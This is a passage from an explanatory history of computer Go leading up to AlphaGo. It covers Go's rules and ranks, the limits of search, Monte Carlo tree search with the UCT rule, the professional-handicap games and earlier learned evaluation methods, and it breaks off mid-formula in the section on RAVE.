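# How AlphaGo Began: The Research Question, the Earlier Work on Computer Go and the Team at DeepMind

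## What was AlphaGo, and why was Go hard for computers?

AlphaGo was a program that DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built to play the board game Go. In October 2015 it became the first program to beat a professional player on a full-sized board without a handicap. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in the world. David Silver, who led the research, has since described the start of the project as a small investigation into whether a neural network could evaluate a Go position. Many researchers would have expected the answer to be no, because of the rules of Go and the way computers played chess.

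### The game and its grades

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. The board starts empty, and Black goes first. Stones never move once placed, but they can be removed. The British Go Association's *How to Play*, a guide for beginners, calls the empty points directly next to a stone along the lines its "liberties". Neighbouring stones of one colour form a string and share their liberties, and when the opponent fills the last of these, the whole string is removed.

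Each player mainly tries to surround empty points, which are called territory. When neither side can gain anything more, both pass and the game ends. Each player then scores one for every point of territory and one for every captured stone. (Chinese rules count differently but usually give the same winner.) White also receives about seven points to compensate for going second.

Under the capture rule, some strings can never be captured and others cannot be saved, which matters a good deal for computers. Suppose a black string encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. White would have to fill both to capture it, but the first white stone in either eye would have no liberties, and the rules forbid such a move. The string is therefore safe for the rest of the game. A string is dead if it cannot make two eyes and is surrounded by safe enemy stones. Players seldom capture a dead string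 during play and instead remove it at the end of the game.

Amateur Go players start at 25-kyu and rise to 1-kyu, then from 1-dan to 8-dan, according to *Dan and Kyu ranks*, a short guide from the Nihon Ki-in, Japan's professional Go association. Professionals have a separate scale from 1-dan to 9-dan, and the association calls professional grades "incomparably stronger" than amateur ones. A difference of one amateur grade is worth roughly one handicap stone, which is a free move for the weaker player at the start, while the steps between professional grades are much smaller.

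The same dan number can thus refer to players of very different strength. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that presented AlphaGo, gives a grade of 2 dan both to Fan Hui, the professional whom AlphaGo beat in 2015, and to Pachi, a free Go program. Pachi's was an amateur grade on an internet server, and Fan Hui was far stronger.

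### How a chess program searches

Chess and Go have no hidden information and no element of chance. Every position in such a game has a definite result under perfect play, and in principle a computer can find it by searching a tree of possible moves. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and every path ends in a finished game. The computer starts from the finished games, where the rules determine who has won, and works backwards, selecting at each position the branch that is best for the player to move. When it reaches the root, it has found the result and the right move.

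The tree is far too big for this. With b legal moves in a typical position and d moves in a typical game, it contains about bᵈ sequences of moves. Silver and colleagues estimate that b ≈ 35 and d ≈ 80 for chess, and b ≈ 250 and d ≈ 150 for Go. With these estimates, bᵈ has 124 digits for chess and 360 digits for Go.

Chess programs got round the problem by stopping the search early. A program looks some number of moves ahead and applies an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a score. It passes the scores back up the tree as if they were final results. Programmers could write a serviceable formula for chess by hand because so much of what matters is visible on the board. A queen is worth more than a rook and a rook more than a pawn, so adding up the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead, and the programmer can refine it with terms for things like king safety. The formula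 doesn't need to be very good. If it misses a threat to the queen, a search one or two moves deeper will find the capture.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked this way, with a handwritten evaluation function. Silver and colleagues note that stopping the search early and evaluating the position also produced superhuman programs for checkers and othello.

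### Why the method failed in Go

Part of the difficulty was the number of possible moves. By the estimates above, looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess and about 3.9 billion in Go. But chess is also much too large to search to the end, and faster computers could have made up some of the difference. Go programs also lacked a usable evaluation function, which chess programs had. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014), the first paper from the work that led to AlphaGo, calls this lack the most frequently cited reason for the difficulty of Go.

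Popular accounts more often cite the number of positions in Go, correctly given as about 10¹⁷⁰. Each of the 361 points can be empty, black or white, which allows 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷². Most of these are illegal because they contain a string with no liberties. *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) reports that simulations in the early 1990s had already suggested that about 1.2% were legal, and that John Tromp completed the exact count, roughly 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰, in January 2016.

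That number counts positions, though people often mistake it for the number of games. In *AlphaGo and the Standard Mistake in Research and Journalism*, a post to a mailing list for Go programmers, Jasiek (2016) pointed out that nobody knows how many legal games there are. The 360-digit figure is only an estimate for games of typical length. There are too many positions for an evaluation function to use a lookup table. After the opening, a program will nearly always face a position that has never occurred before, so it needs a way of judging positions that also works on new ones.

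Counting the stones doesn't help with that. All stones are alike, and because the players take turns, they will have placed the same number, give or take one. The count therefore shows little except who has captured more. A stone's value depends on the stones around it, and sometimes on stones at the far side of the board.

Counting territory instead doesn't help much, because for most of the game there isn't much of it. The players sketch out areas that the opponent can still invade or shrink, and the borders close only towards the end. A program that stops its search at move 60 of a 150-move game therefore has to score areas that neither player owns yet.

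A program also has to determine which stones are alive, and a single move can change the answer. In an example from the British Go Association's guide, a black string at the edge of the board has room for two eyes, which would make it permanently safe, provided that Black gets to play on one particular point. If White plays there first, the string is dead and its stones become White's points. With a large string, that can decide the game. The two positions differ by only one stone, and the dead string stays on the board, perhaps for another hundred moves, looking much like a live one, which makes it harder for a program to tell them apart.

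Maddison and colleagues describe the same difficulty mathematically, writing that sharp tactics make the true value of a position change abruptly between nearly identical positions. A handwritten formula that adds up small features of the board handles such changes poorly. According to Maddison and colleagues, these abrupt changes and the enormous number of positions had led many researchers to conclude that it was impossible to represent and learn a function for the value of a position.

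The best Go programs of the time used Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates who is ahead by playing many fast simulated games from a position to the end. This method had brought them to the level of strong amateurs. Silver and Hassabis (2016) recalled in *AlphaGo*, a post for a general audience, that experts had expected to wait at least another ten years for a program that could beat an elite professional.

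A strong Go player, however, can glance at a board and have a fair idea of who is ahead and where the next move should go, often without being able to explain why. So players have some sort of good evaluation function in their heads, even though no programmer had managed to write it down. It was still possible that a program could learn it from examples.

### The terms the rest depends on

Position evaluation means judging, from the stones on the board alone, who is likely to win or which move is good. These two judgements are represented by different mathematical objects.

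The policy is the rule for choosing a move, and it gives each legal move in a position a probability. On an empty board, for example, a policy that imitates experts would give nearly all of the probability to points near the corners and almost none to points on the outermost line.

A value function predicts the result of the game from a given position. Silver and colleagues score a win as +1 and a loss as −1, and define the value as the average result if both players choose their moves according to a given policy. If Black would win eight games out of ten from a certain position, its value for Black is 0.8 − 0.2, or +0.6. The policy is part of the definition because the same position may be a sure win between professionals and close to a coin toss between beginners. A chess program's handwritten formula is meant to approximate the value in the special case where both players play perfectly.

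The program can use a value function to stop searching before the end of the game, which makes the search tree shallower. It can also use a policy to skip moves that no sensible player would consider, which makes the tree narrower.

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights, arranged in layers, each of which works on the output of the layer before. A deep network has many layers. In a convolutional neural network, each layer slides the same small filters across a whole grid. If a filter responds to a lone white stone with black stones on three sides, it will respond to that pattern anywhere on the board, so the network doesn't have to learn the pattern separately for each of the 361 points. Engineers had developed such networks mainly for images, and by 2014 the networks were far better than older methods at recognising objects in photographs. A Go board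 resembles a very small image, because it is a grid with three possible "colours" at each point (black, white or empty).

The weights begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them. In supervised learning, each training example comes with a known answer. For Go, the example is a position from a recorded game, and the answer is the move the human played there. After each example, a training program shifts the weights slightly so that the network gives that move a higher probability. With enough examples, the resulting policy resembles the players in the records, including their mistakes, because it is trained to predict the human's move whether or not that move was good.

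Reinforcement learning replaces the known answers with a reward. The program plays a whole game of Go, and training then makes its moves more likely if it won and less likely if it lost. This signal is crude, because a lost game may contain a hundred good moves and one terrible one, and training makes all of them less likely. Over many games, these errors tend to cancel out. The advantage of the reward is that it measures winning, which is what the programmers want. When a deep neural network represents the policy or the value function, the method is called deep reinforcement learning.

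In self-play, a program plays against a copy of itself or an earlier version, so it can play continuously without a human opponent. Self-play can also produce positions with known results, from which a network can learn a value function.

AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with a policy network, which proposed moves, and a value network, which estimated who would win.

### The main dates

The public record runs from the first paper to the match in Seoul, a span of fifteen months.

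- December 2014: Maddison and colleagues, four authors in all, released their paper on a convolutional network that had learned from human games to choose Go moves.
- 5–9 October 2015: AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the reigning European champion, by five games to nil. They played behind closed doors at DeepMind's London office.
- 28 January 2016: the journal *Nature* published the paper by Silver and colleagues, which described the complete program and the match against Fan Hui. It had twenty authors.
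- 9–15 March 2016: AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a professional 9 dan, in Seoul. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, a running account of the match by DeepMind's chief executive, gives the final score as four games to one.

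## How far had search taken computer Go by 2014?

Until 2006, most computer Go programmers tried to encode good players' knowledge by hand, and their programs remained weak. A new kind of search then took programs from the level of a middling club player to that of a very strong amateur in about six years, after which progress slowed.

### The handcrafted programs

From 1987 the Ing Foundation of Taiwan sponsored an annual tournament for Go programs. The winner then played trainee professionals, who were about as strong as 6-dan amateurs and gave the program handicap stones. According to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, the prize grew as the handicap shrank, and no program ever earned the top prize of more than a million US dollars, offered for a win without a handicap.

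Silver, who started working on computer Go in about 2003, described the state of the field in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *David Silver*, recorded shortly before the Covid pandemic. In 2000, when the prize expired, a nine-year-old gave the strongest program nine free moves and still beat it. An expert on computer Go beat the same program after giving it 29 free moves.

Other sources support most of this. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, a review of the field by Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud (2013), reports that a program first beat the trainees with 17 stones in 1991 and with 11 in 1997, and that none had won with nine by 2000. Silver is the only source for the child's age. The British Go Association's history doesn't mention the 29-stone game, but it reports that in 1998 very strong players could still beat programs while giving them 25 to 30 stones.

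A program could win with 11 stones and lose with 29 mainly because some opponents knew it much better than others. The website computer-go.info, which lists games between people and Go programs, gives the example of HandTalk, a leading program of the 1990s. In 1995 three trainees who had played HandTalk only once before gave it 13 stones, and two of them lost. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur much weaker than the trainees, studied the commercial version's weaknesses over many games, then gave it 20 stones and won.

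The 11-stone win is therefore the better guide to the programs' strength against a stranger. At one stone per grade, 11 stones below 6-dan is 6-kyu. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) gives the same grade for the best handcrafted programs on KGS, an internet server where people and programs play for ranks.

These programs had many separate parts. Couëtoux and colleagues list several thousand handmade patterns of stones, a library of corner openings, a function that spread "influence" outwards from each stone to estimate who would own the empty points, and small searches that checked whether a particular string could be captured. Silver calls such a program a "collage" and says it was brittle because the parts were hard to fit together. The British Go Association says faster computers barely helped.

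### Judging a position by random games

In 1993 Bernd Brügmann tried a different approach in a program called Gobble. It evaluated moves with rollouts, which don't require anyone to write an evaluation function. From the position after each move, the program played random moves for both sides until the game was over and the rules determined the winner. It did this many times and counted the wins. *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) gives an example in which random games lead to a win 73% of the time after move A and 54% of the time after move B, so the program chooses A.

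Gelly and colleagues offer an explanation for why random play is useful even in a game as exact as Go. If a program always played its rollouts the same way, it would get just one game from each position, and a single blunder in that game could ruin the estimate. Random moves produce many different games, so the average result depends less on any one mistake. The average also separates positions that are easy to win from those that a player can win only by finding a long series of exact moves.

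But simple averaging has a serious flaw. Suppose Black threatens to capture a large white string, and only one of White's 200 possible replies saves it. White will play that reply immediately in only about one random game in 200, so Black's move looks superb, although any competent opponent would answer it. Gobble was much weaker than the handcrafted programs, and for several years few people followed it up.

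### Monte Carlo tree search

The remedy was to keep a record of the opponent's replies as well. Rémi Coulom, in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006), combined rollouts with a tree that grew a little after each simulated game, and used the method in a program called Crazy Stone. Researchers now usually divide each simulation into four steps:

1. Selection: the program starts at the current position, which is the root of the tree, and follows moves down the tree. At each position it favours moves that have done well in earlier simulations, until it reaches a position where the stored tree ends.
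2. Expansion: it adds a new position to the tree.
3. Rollout: from the new position it plays fast, more or less random moves for both sides until the game is over.
4. Backing up: it adds the result to the totals of every position in the tree that it passed through. It then discards the moves of the rollout.

The program repeats this thousands or millions of times. In the example above, the tree soon contains White's possible replies to the threat, each with its own record. The reply that saves the string does better for White than the others, so the program selects it more and more often, and the average for Black's move falls. The program finds the right reply without any knowledge of Go beyond the rules.

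The tree grows much deeper along promising lines than along poor ones. The program can also stop at any time and play the best move found so far. It usually picks the move with the most simulations or the most wins, which isn't always the one with the highest win percentage. Schaeffer and colleagues compare a move that has won 7 games out of 10 with one that has won 65,000 out of 100,000. The second move is the safer choice, because the first move's 70% rests on only ten games.

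Crazy Stone averaged the final scores of its simulated games, whereas most later programs counted wins. Also unlike later programs, it didn't back up the plain average of all simulations through a position. Coulom had found that this average worked poorly because it includes simulations spent on bad moves, and so underestimates the position. Using the value of the best-looking move didn't work well either. It overestimates the position, because with few simulations the best-looking move is often just the luckiest.

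Coulom measured the errors of the average and the maximum on 1,500 positions from a 9 by 9 board. After 128 simulations, the average was too low by about 3 points and the maximum too high by 37, on a board with only 81 points. After 262,000 simulations, both were within a point. Crazy Stone therefore used a mixture that started close to the average and moved towards the value of the most-searched move as the number of simulations grew.

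### The UCT rule

Coulom's selection rule divided the simulations among moves according to each move's estimated chance of being better than the one that currently looked best. The same year, Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed a simpler rule with a mathematical guarantee in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006). They treated choosing a move as the problem of a gambler deciding which slot machine to play.

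The gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Someone who always plays the machine with the best record so far may miss a better one that happened to start badly, while someone who plays them all equally wastes money on the bad ones. A known solution is to add a bonus to each machine's average, which is larger the less often the gambler has played it, and then to play the machine with the highest total. Kocsis and Szepesvári applied this at every position in the tree and called the method UCT, for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". The program selects the move with the largest value of

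mean + c × √(ln N / n)

Here the mean is the fraction of simulations through the move that ended in a win for the player making it. N is the number of simulations that passed through the position, n is the number that continued with this move, and ln is the natural logarithm. The programmer chooses the constant c, and a larger c makes the program explore more.

Suppose c = 1 and a position has had 100 simulations, split between two moves. Move A has 60 visits and has won 55% of them. Move B has 40 visits and has won 50%.

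- A scores 0.55 + √(4.605 / 60) = 0.55 + 0.277, or about 0.83.
- B scores 0.50 + √(4.605 / 40) = 0.50 + 0.339, or about 0.84.

The program tries B next because B's record is less certain, even though A's is better. If B loses that game, its score drops to about 0.823, just below A's 0.827, and the program returns to A. If B wins, its score rises to about 0.85 and the program tries it again. The bonus for a neglected move grows slowly as N grows, so the program never abandons a move permanently.

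A move with no visits has no mean, and the formula would divide by zero. As n approaches zero, the bonus grows without limit, so programmers commonly give an unvisited move an infinite score, which makes the program try every move once before comparing any of them. If they gave it a score of zero instead, any move with a single win would rank above it, and the program might never try the best move. Trying every move once takes the first 361 simulations on an empty 19 by 19 Go board, and the program then has to do much the same at every position further down. This is one reason programmers started to give new moves a prior, an estimate of how good a move is before the search has tried it.

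Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT's probability of choosing a wrong move at the root falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. They tested UCT on artificial game trees and a sailing problem, but not on Go. Gelly, Kocsis, Szepesvári and their colleagues warn that UCT's values may take a very long time to settle.

The exploration bonus also mattered less in Go than the theory might suggest. MoGo, a French program, played best with the bonus turned off (c set to zero) once it also counted the results of simulations in which a move was played later. Couëtoux and colleagues judged that knowledge of Go, in the tree and in the rollouts, added much more to a program's strength than the gambling formula did.

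### From small boards to professional opponents

Coulom first tested Crazy Stone on a 9 by 9 board against GNU Go, a free handcrafted program. Crazy Stone won 25% of games when it had four minutes per game, 32% with eight and 36% with sixteen. It was still the weaker program, but it seemed to improve with more computing time. Each match had only 100 games, so chance could account for part of the rise. Crazy Stone lost mostly through long tactical sequences and won through better judgement of the whole board. Later in 2006, it won the 9 by 9 tournament at the Computer Olympiad.

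Coulom wrote that a search of this kind "does not seem reasonable" for the full board, but results a year later proved him wrong. In 2007 MoGo won the 19 by 19 tournament at the Computer Olympiad, and Coulom's own Crazy Stone won the first UEC Cup, which became the largest full-board tournament for programs. Programs using Monte Carlo tree search won every later edition of both tournaments up to 2013.

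Go programs first beat professionals on the small 9 by 9 board. In 2007 MoGo beat Guo Juan, a professional 5 dan, in a fast game with ten minutes per side, according to Gelly and colleagues. Couëtoux and colleagues omit this game and begin their list of wins in March 2008, when MoGo beat Catalin Taranu, another professional 5 dan, in a slower game. In August 2009 Fuego, an open-source program from the University of Alberta, beat Chou Chun-hsun, a professional 9 dan. This was the first win by a program over a top professional without a handicap, though still on 9 by 9. By the end of 2013 Couëtoux and colleagues considered the best programs equal to the best humans on that board, although a year earlier three professionals had won all six games against Zen, a leading Japanese program.

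On the full board, programs still needed handicap stones, but the number fell quickly. In August 2008 MoGo beat Kim Myungwan, a professional 8 dan, with nine stones, while running on a supercomputer. Kim put its strength at 2 or 3 amateur dan. Crazy Stone beat Aoba Kaori, a professional 4 dan, with eight stones that September and with seven in December. MoGo beat Chou with seven in February 2009, and the free program Pachi did the same in May 2011. Zen had by then beaten Aoba with six, in November 2010. (Couëtoux and colleagues give five for that game, but both Gelly and colleagues and computer-go.info give six.)

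In March 2012 Zen played two games against Takemiya Masaki, a professional 9 dan and former world champion. It won by 11 points with a handicap of five stones, and then by 20 points with four. According to the British Go Association, Takemiya said, "I had no idea that computer go had come this far."

Zen's rank on KGS also rose. Around the start of 2011 it was 4 dan, which placed it within the top 5% of about 30,000 ranked players, according to Gelly and colleagues. By about the time of the Takemiya games it had reached 6 dan in games with 15 seconds per move, and in November 2013 it was steady at 6 dan.

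### The plateau at four stones

Over the next two years the handicap hardly changed. The table lists the main full-board games in which a professional gave four stones to Zen or Crazy Stone, the strongest programs of the time.

| Date | Professional | Program | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Takemiya Masaki, 9 dan | Zen | Program |
| June 2012 | Joanne Missingham, 6 dan | Zen | Professional |
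| June 2012 | Chou Chun-hsun, 9 dan | Zen | Program |
| August 2012 | Catalin Taranu, 5 dan | Crazy Stone | One game each |
| November 2012 | Ha Yongil, 5 dan | Zen | Program |
| March 2013 | Ishida Yoshio, 9 dan | Crazy Stone | Program |
| March 2013 | Ishida Yoshio, 9 dan | Zen | Professional |
| March 2014 | Yoda Norimoto, 9 dan | Crazy Stone | Program |
| March 2014 | Yoda Norimoto, 9 dan | Zen | Professional |

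The handicap had fallen from nine stones to four between August 2008 and March 2012. In March 2014 four stones still gave a close contest, and a year later Cho Chikun, another 9 dan, beat Crazy Stone after giving it three stones. Zen may have beaten a top professional with three stones in June 2013. The British Go Association's history reports the win, but computer-go.info lists the opponent only as a 9 dan on an internet server, which is not a professional grade.

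Without a handicap, the best programs were about level with the best amateurs outside Asia. In 2014 Franz-Josef Dickhut, a 6-dan amateur who had won the German championship eleven times, beat Crazy Stone three games to one. Crazy Stone won the first game by a point and a half.

Silver later said that the programs had "plateaued" and that no amount of effort could lift them above amateur dan level. In July 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom had helped to develop Fuego, were more optimistic. They wrote that progress had been slower in the past few years, but they expected programs to match the best humans eventually. The games don't show whether progress had stopped or only slowed, because there were few of them, many had short time limits, and the British Go Association doubts how seriously the professionals took them.

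In a May 2014 *Wired* article, the journalist Alan Levinovitz asked Coulom when a program would beat a professional without a handicap. Coulom guessed maybe ten years, but added that he didn't like to make predictions. His guess was a little more tentative than the "at least another ten years" that Silver and Hassabis later attributed to experts.

The guess of ten years was also reasonable on the evidence. If the handicap had kept falling as it did from 2008 to 2012, it would have reached zero in about early 2015, but the results since 2012 gave little sign of any further fall. Ten years was between those two projections. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui seventeen months after the article appeared.

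### Why specialists blamed missing knowledge

More computing power made the programs stronger, but the gains from each doubling shrank. Couëtoux and colleagues report tests in which MoGo played against a copy of itself that had twice as many simulations per move. On the full board, the copy won 90.5% of games with 2,000 simulations against 1,000, but only 58.5% with 512,000 against 256,000.

Some positions remained difficult however long the program searched. One example is a capturing race, in which a black string and a white string surround each other and each player tries to fill the other's liberties first. A human can judge the race in seconds by counting the liberties. If both strings have eight, whoever moves first wins, so the player to move must start at once. If one has eight and the other six, the race is already decided, and the leader should play elsewhere.

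For a program that uses Monte Carlo tree search, the same race is a very large search problem. A player can fill eight liberties in 40,320 different orders. Most of these orders lead to the same result, but the program uses its simulations to compare them as separate lines. The tree therefore doesn't reach the end of the race, and the rollouts, in which both sides play partly at random, often give the wrong winner. According to Couëtoux and colleagues, no program of 2013 could reliably tell a race that needed an immediate move from one that was already over. Programs had similar trouble with several fights at once, and with moves whose effects appeared only much later in the game.

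Programmers dealt with such weaknesses by adding knowledge of Go. They biased the tree towards moves that fitted common patterns, and they changed the rollouts so that both sides would, for example, rescue stones that were about to be captured. In the first years of Monte Carlo tree search, programmers could write a competitive program without knowing much about Go, but by 2013 all the strong programs contained a good deal of expert knowledge. Couëtoux and colleagues called encoding that knowledge "the key bottleneck", as it had been for the handcrafted programs.

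Adding Go knowledge to the rollouts was hard, and not only because someone had to write it down. A rollout has to be fast, with typical programs aiming for around a millionth of a second per move, which leaves no time for careful judgement. Gelly and Silver had also found that a stronger rollout policy could produce a weaker search. The two sides' mistakes need to balance out so that the average result is about right. If a new rule helps the attacker more than the defender, each rollout may look more sensible while the average becomes less accurate.

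Maddison and colleagues took the same view in December 2014. They attributed most of the recent progress to more and better knowledge, and wrote that specialists widely believed knowledge was the main bottleneck. They pointed out that all this knowledge had to take the form of an evaluation function or a preference for some moves over others. Monte Carlo tree search had let programs play fairly well without a good way of judging a position, but programmers needed one to get much further.

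## How had machine learning been tried in Go before AlphaGo?

Even if programmers couldn't write down what good players know, a program might learn it from games. Researchers had been trying this since the early 1990s, well before Monte Carlo tree search. Some had programs play against themselves and learn to predict the winner, which produces a value function. Others trained programs to predict experts' moves, which produces a policy. Neither approach alone led to a strong player on the full board, and learned knowledge helped most when programmers used it in a search.

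### Learning from self-play

The inspiration was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro of IBM. It learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself, and by the early 1990s it could compete with the best human players. Tesauro used temporal-difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton had developed in the 1980s. The program doesn't wait for the end of the game to correct a prediction. It moves its prediction for each position towards its prediction for the next one:

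new V(s) = V(s) + α × [V(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the predicted probability that Black wins from position s, and s′ is the next position in the game. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. For the last position, the actual result (1 for a Black win, 0 for a loss) replaces V(s′).

If α is 0.5 and the program gives Black a 0.50 chance of winning in one position and a 0.70 chance a move later, it raises the first prediction to 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.20, or 0.60. The later prediction is usually better because it is made closer to the end of the game.

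All the predictions start as guesses. Real information enters only when a game ends, and it then spreads back to earlier positions over repeated games. If a game ends with positions A, B and C, all valued at 0.50, and Black wins it repeatedly in the same way, the first game raises C to 0.75 and leaves A and B unchanged. In the second game, B moves towards C's new value and reaches 0.625. A first changes in the third game, when it rises to 0.5625. With a neural network, each correction changes weights that many positions share, so the program also learns about positions it has never seen.

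Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski tried temporal difference learning on a 9 by 9 board in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go* (1994). They began with an ordinary network that took in the whole board and predicted the final margin. It needed 659,000 games of self-play to become slightly better than Wally, a weak free program.

They then built some facts about Go into the network by making it convolutional and having its evaluation reverse when the colours of all the stones were swapped. The network also predicted who would own each point at the end of the game, instead of only the total score, so each finished game gave it 81 answers to learn from. A version with fewer than 500 weights surpassed Wally after only 3,000 games of self-play.

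Schraudolph and colleagues' best result was a win over The Many Faces of Go, a commercial program set to a low playing level. The winning network first trained against Wally for about 2,000 games, until it started to exploit Wally's particular weaknesses and got worse against other opponents. The researchers then switched it to playing Many Faces, and after another 1,000 games it could beat that program reliably. *Reinforcement Learning and Simulation-Based Search in Computer Go* (Silver, 2009), the doctoral thesis of AlphaGo's later lead researcher, mistakenly credits the win to 3,000 games of self-play. Schraudolph and colleagues had found that networks learned more slowly from self-play, because a beginner learns little from playing another beginner.

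Two years later, *The Integration of A Priori Knowledge into a Go Playing Neural Network* (Enzenberger, 1996) got further with self-play by giving the network more knowledge of Go. The program, NeuroGo, treated each string as a single unit, since its stones live or die together. Handwritten code gave the network the number of liberties each string had, whether the opponent could capture it in a simple forced sequence, and which other strings were near enough to matter. Other code identified strings that were certain to live and overrode the network's evaluation of them.

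After about 4,500 games against itself, the largest version of NeuroGo played evenly with Many Faces, set to level 8 of 20, on a 9 by 9 board. Enzenberger says the program by Schraudolph and colleagues had beaten Many Faces at level 2 or 3. A later NeuroGo won the silver medal in the 9 by 9 event at the 2003 Computer Olympiad. It was much weaker on the full board, at around 13-kyu according to Maddison and colleagues.

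### Silver's patterns

Silver's doctoral research at the University of Alberta, under Sutton, instead removed nearly all the handmade knowledge. Silver's program, RLGO, was given the rules and the fact that the board is a grid. It had one feature for every possible arrangement of black, white and empty points in each 1 by 1, 2 by 2 and 3 by 3 square on a 9 by 9 board, for a total of 969,894 features. Features that were rotations, reflections or colour reversals of each other shared a weight, which left just over 60,000 weights to learn.

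To evaluate a position, RLGO added up the weights of the patterns on the board and converted the sum x into Black's probability of winning with the function 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). A sum of 0 gives Black a 50% chance and a sum of 1 gives 73%. The weights all started at zero, and the program adjusted them by temporal-difference learning over a million games against itself. It chose one move in ten at random so that it didn't keep repeating the same game.

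RLGO learned a fair amount of what players call good shape, such as connecting its own stones, cutting the opponent's, avoiding inefficient clumps and making two eyes in a corner. But it could only recognise patterns that fit in a 3 by 3 square. In one published game it built a big lead, then spent two moves making eyes for the wrong group and lost.

Silver measured the result on the Computer Go Server, where programs play each other for ratings. GnuGo, the free handcrafted program, has a fixed rating of 1800 there. RLGO reached 1050 when it looked one move ahead and 1350 when it looked five moves ahead. A program rated 200 points above its opponent wins about 75% of games, so RLGO at 1350 could be expected to beat GnuGo in about 7% of games.

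Silver then had the program keep learning during the game. Before each move, RLGO played thousands of games against itself from the current position and adjusted its weights to suit that position. The patterns were the same, but a usually bad shape could now get a high weight if it worked in that position. This raised the rating to 2030, and adding a conventional search raised it to 2130. No program without Monte Carlo methods had previously done better than about 1850, but the best programs with Monte Carlo tree search were above 2500.

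In his 2009 thesis, Silver concluded from this that "it may be futile to attempt to learn a single evaluation function" for the vast number of possible positions in Go, however richly the program describes the board. He argued that a program should instead learn about the current position. In 2014 he and three colleagues tested a single network on positions from the whole game, so by then he must have come to think the idea worth trying.

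The experiments in the thesis didn't really justify the pessimism. They did show that more detail could hurt, since RLGO learned more slowly when Silver gave it separate weights for different stages of the game, with no benefit within a million games. But every version added up small patterns without layers that could combine them into larger ones, so the experiments provided no evidence about deep networks, which were not yet practical for most researchers in 2009.

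### Predicting experts' moves

Self-play is slow partly because the early games are so bad. Supervised learning could instead train a policy on records of expert games, which do not have this problem and were plentiful.

Stern, Herbrich and Graepel (2006), in *Bayesian Pattern Ranking for Move Prediction in the Game of Go*, collected patterns from 181,000 expert games. Each pattern was the arrangement of stones around a possible move, covering anything from the nearest few points to the whole board. For every move in the records, the system treated the expert's choice as having beaten all the other legal moves and adjusted its estimates of the patterns' values accordingly. In a new position, it looked up the largest known pattern around each legal move and calculated the probability that the move was the best. Its first choice matched the expert's in 34% of test positions, compared with 0.5%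 for a random guess among 200 legal moves.

Coulom published a more efficient method in 2007, in *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go*. A move usually has several features. For example, it may capture stones, be next to the opponent's last move and match a known pattern. Coulom treated these features as a team whose strength is the product of its members' strengths. The probability of a move is its team's strength divided by the total strength of the teams for all legal moves.

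In a position with three legal moves, the first might be a capture (strength 8) next to the previous move (strength 3), so its team of features has a strength of 8 × 3 = 24. If the other two moves have strengths of 6 and 2, the total is 32, and the first move gets a probability of 24/32, or 75%. Coulom's algorithm finds the strengths that make the experts' actual moves as likely as possible. Because a feature keeps its strength in any team, the training games don't have to include every combination, and Coulom needed only 652 games to predict 34.9% of experts' moves.

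Crazy Stone also used the method in play, with a small set of these features to choose moves in its rollouts and a larger set of about 17,000 patterns to decide which moves to consider first in the tree search. Silver reports that this version reached 1-kyu against people on the full board.

In *Mimicking Go Experts with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2008), Sutskever and Nair replaced the list of patterns with a network that learned its own filters. It had one hidden layer (between the input and the output) and fewer than 10,000 weights. Maddison and colleagues, who included Sutskever, give its accuracy as 34.6%, about the same as the best pattern systems, but add that it couldn't play Go at any reasonable level.

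A policy can choose the expert's move a third of the time and still play badly. The expert's move is often obvious, such as answering a threat, so matching it is weak evidence of skill. When the policy chooses a different move, that move may be nearly as good or it may lose the game, and the accuracy figure counts both as errors. Silver's thesis suggests another reason for the weak play: these systems mimicked experts without working out the long-term consequences of a move.

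Three quite different methods had now reached similar accuracy, at 34 to 35%. This may have been a natural limit, since strong players often disagree about the best move, or all three models may have been too small or used too little of the board as input. Nobody could tell which until Maddison and colleagues trained a much larger network, with 12 layers, in 2014.

### Putting learned knowledge into the search

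Meanwhile, Silver had started working with Sylvain Gelly, one of MoGo's two original programmers. MoGo was good at working out sequences of moves from the current position, but it began each search without prior knowledge. RLGO's value function held general knowledge, much of it crude, that didn't depend on the position. Gelly and Silver (2007) tried to combine these strengths in *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*.

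They changed the search in two ways. The first change, called rapid action value estimation (RAVE), lets the program learn more from each simulation. In plain UCT, the program uses a simulation's result to evaluate a move only in the exact position where it was played. RAVE also counts the result if the same player made the move later in the simulation. The reasoning is that a good point to play on now is often still good ten moves later. Brügmann's Gobble had used the same idea in 1993, but without a tree.

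In an example from Silver's thesis, the search has tried a black move at c3 once in the current position and lost, so the move's ordinary win rate is 0 out of 1. But Black played c3 at some point in five of the simulations that passed through this position and won three of them, so its RAVE estimate is 3 out of 5. This is a better guess than zero, though it can mislead because the order of moves may decide a close fight.

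MoGo therefore relied on RAVE early on and gradually switched to the ordinary win rate. Leaving out the exploration bonus, the value of a move was

β × (RAVE estimate) + (1 − β) × (ordinary win rate), where β = √(k / (3n + k))

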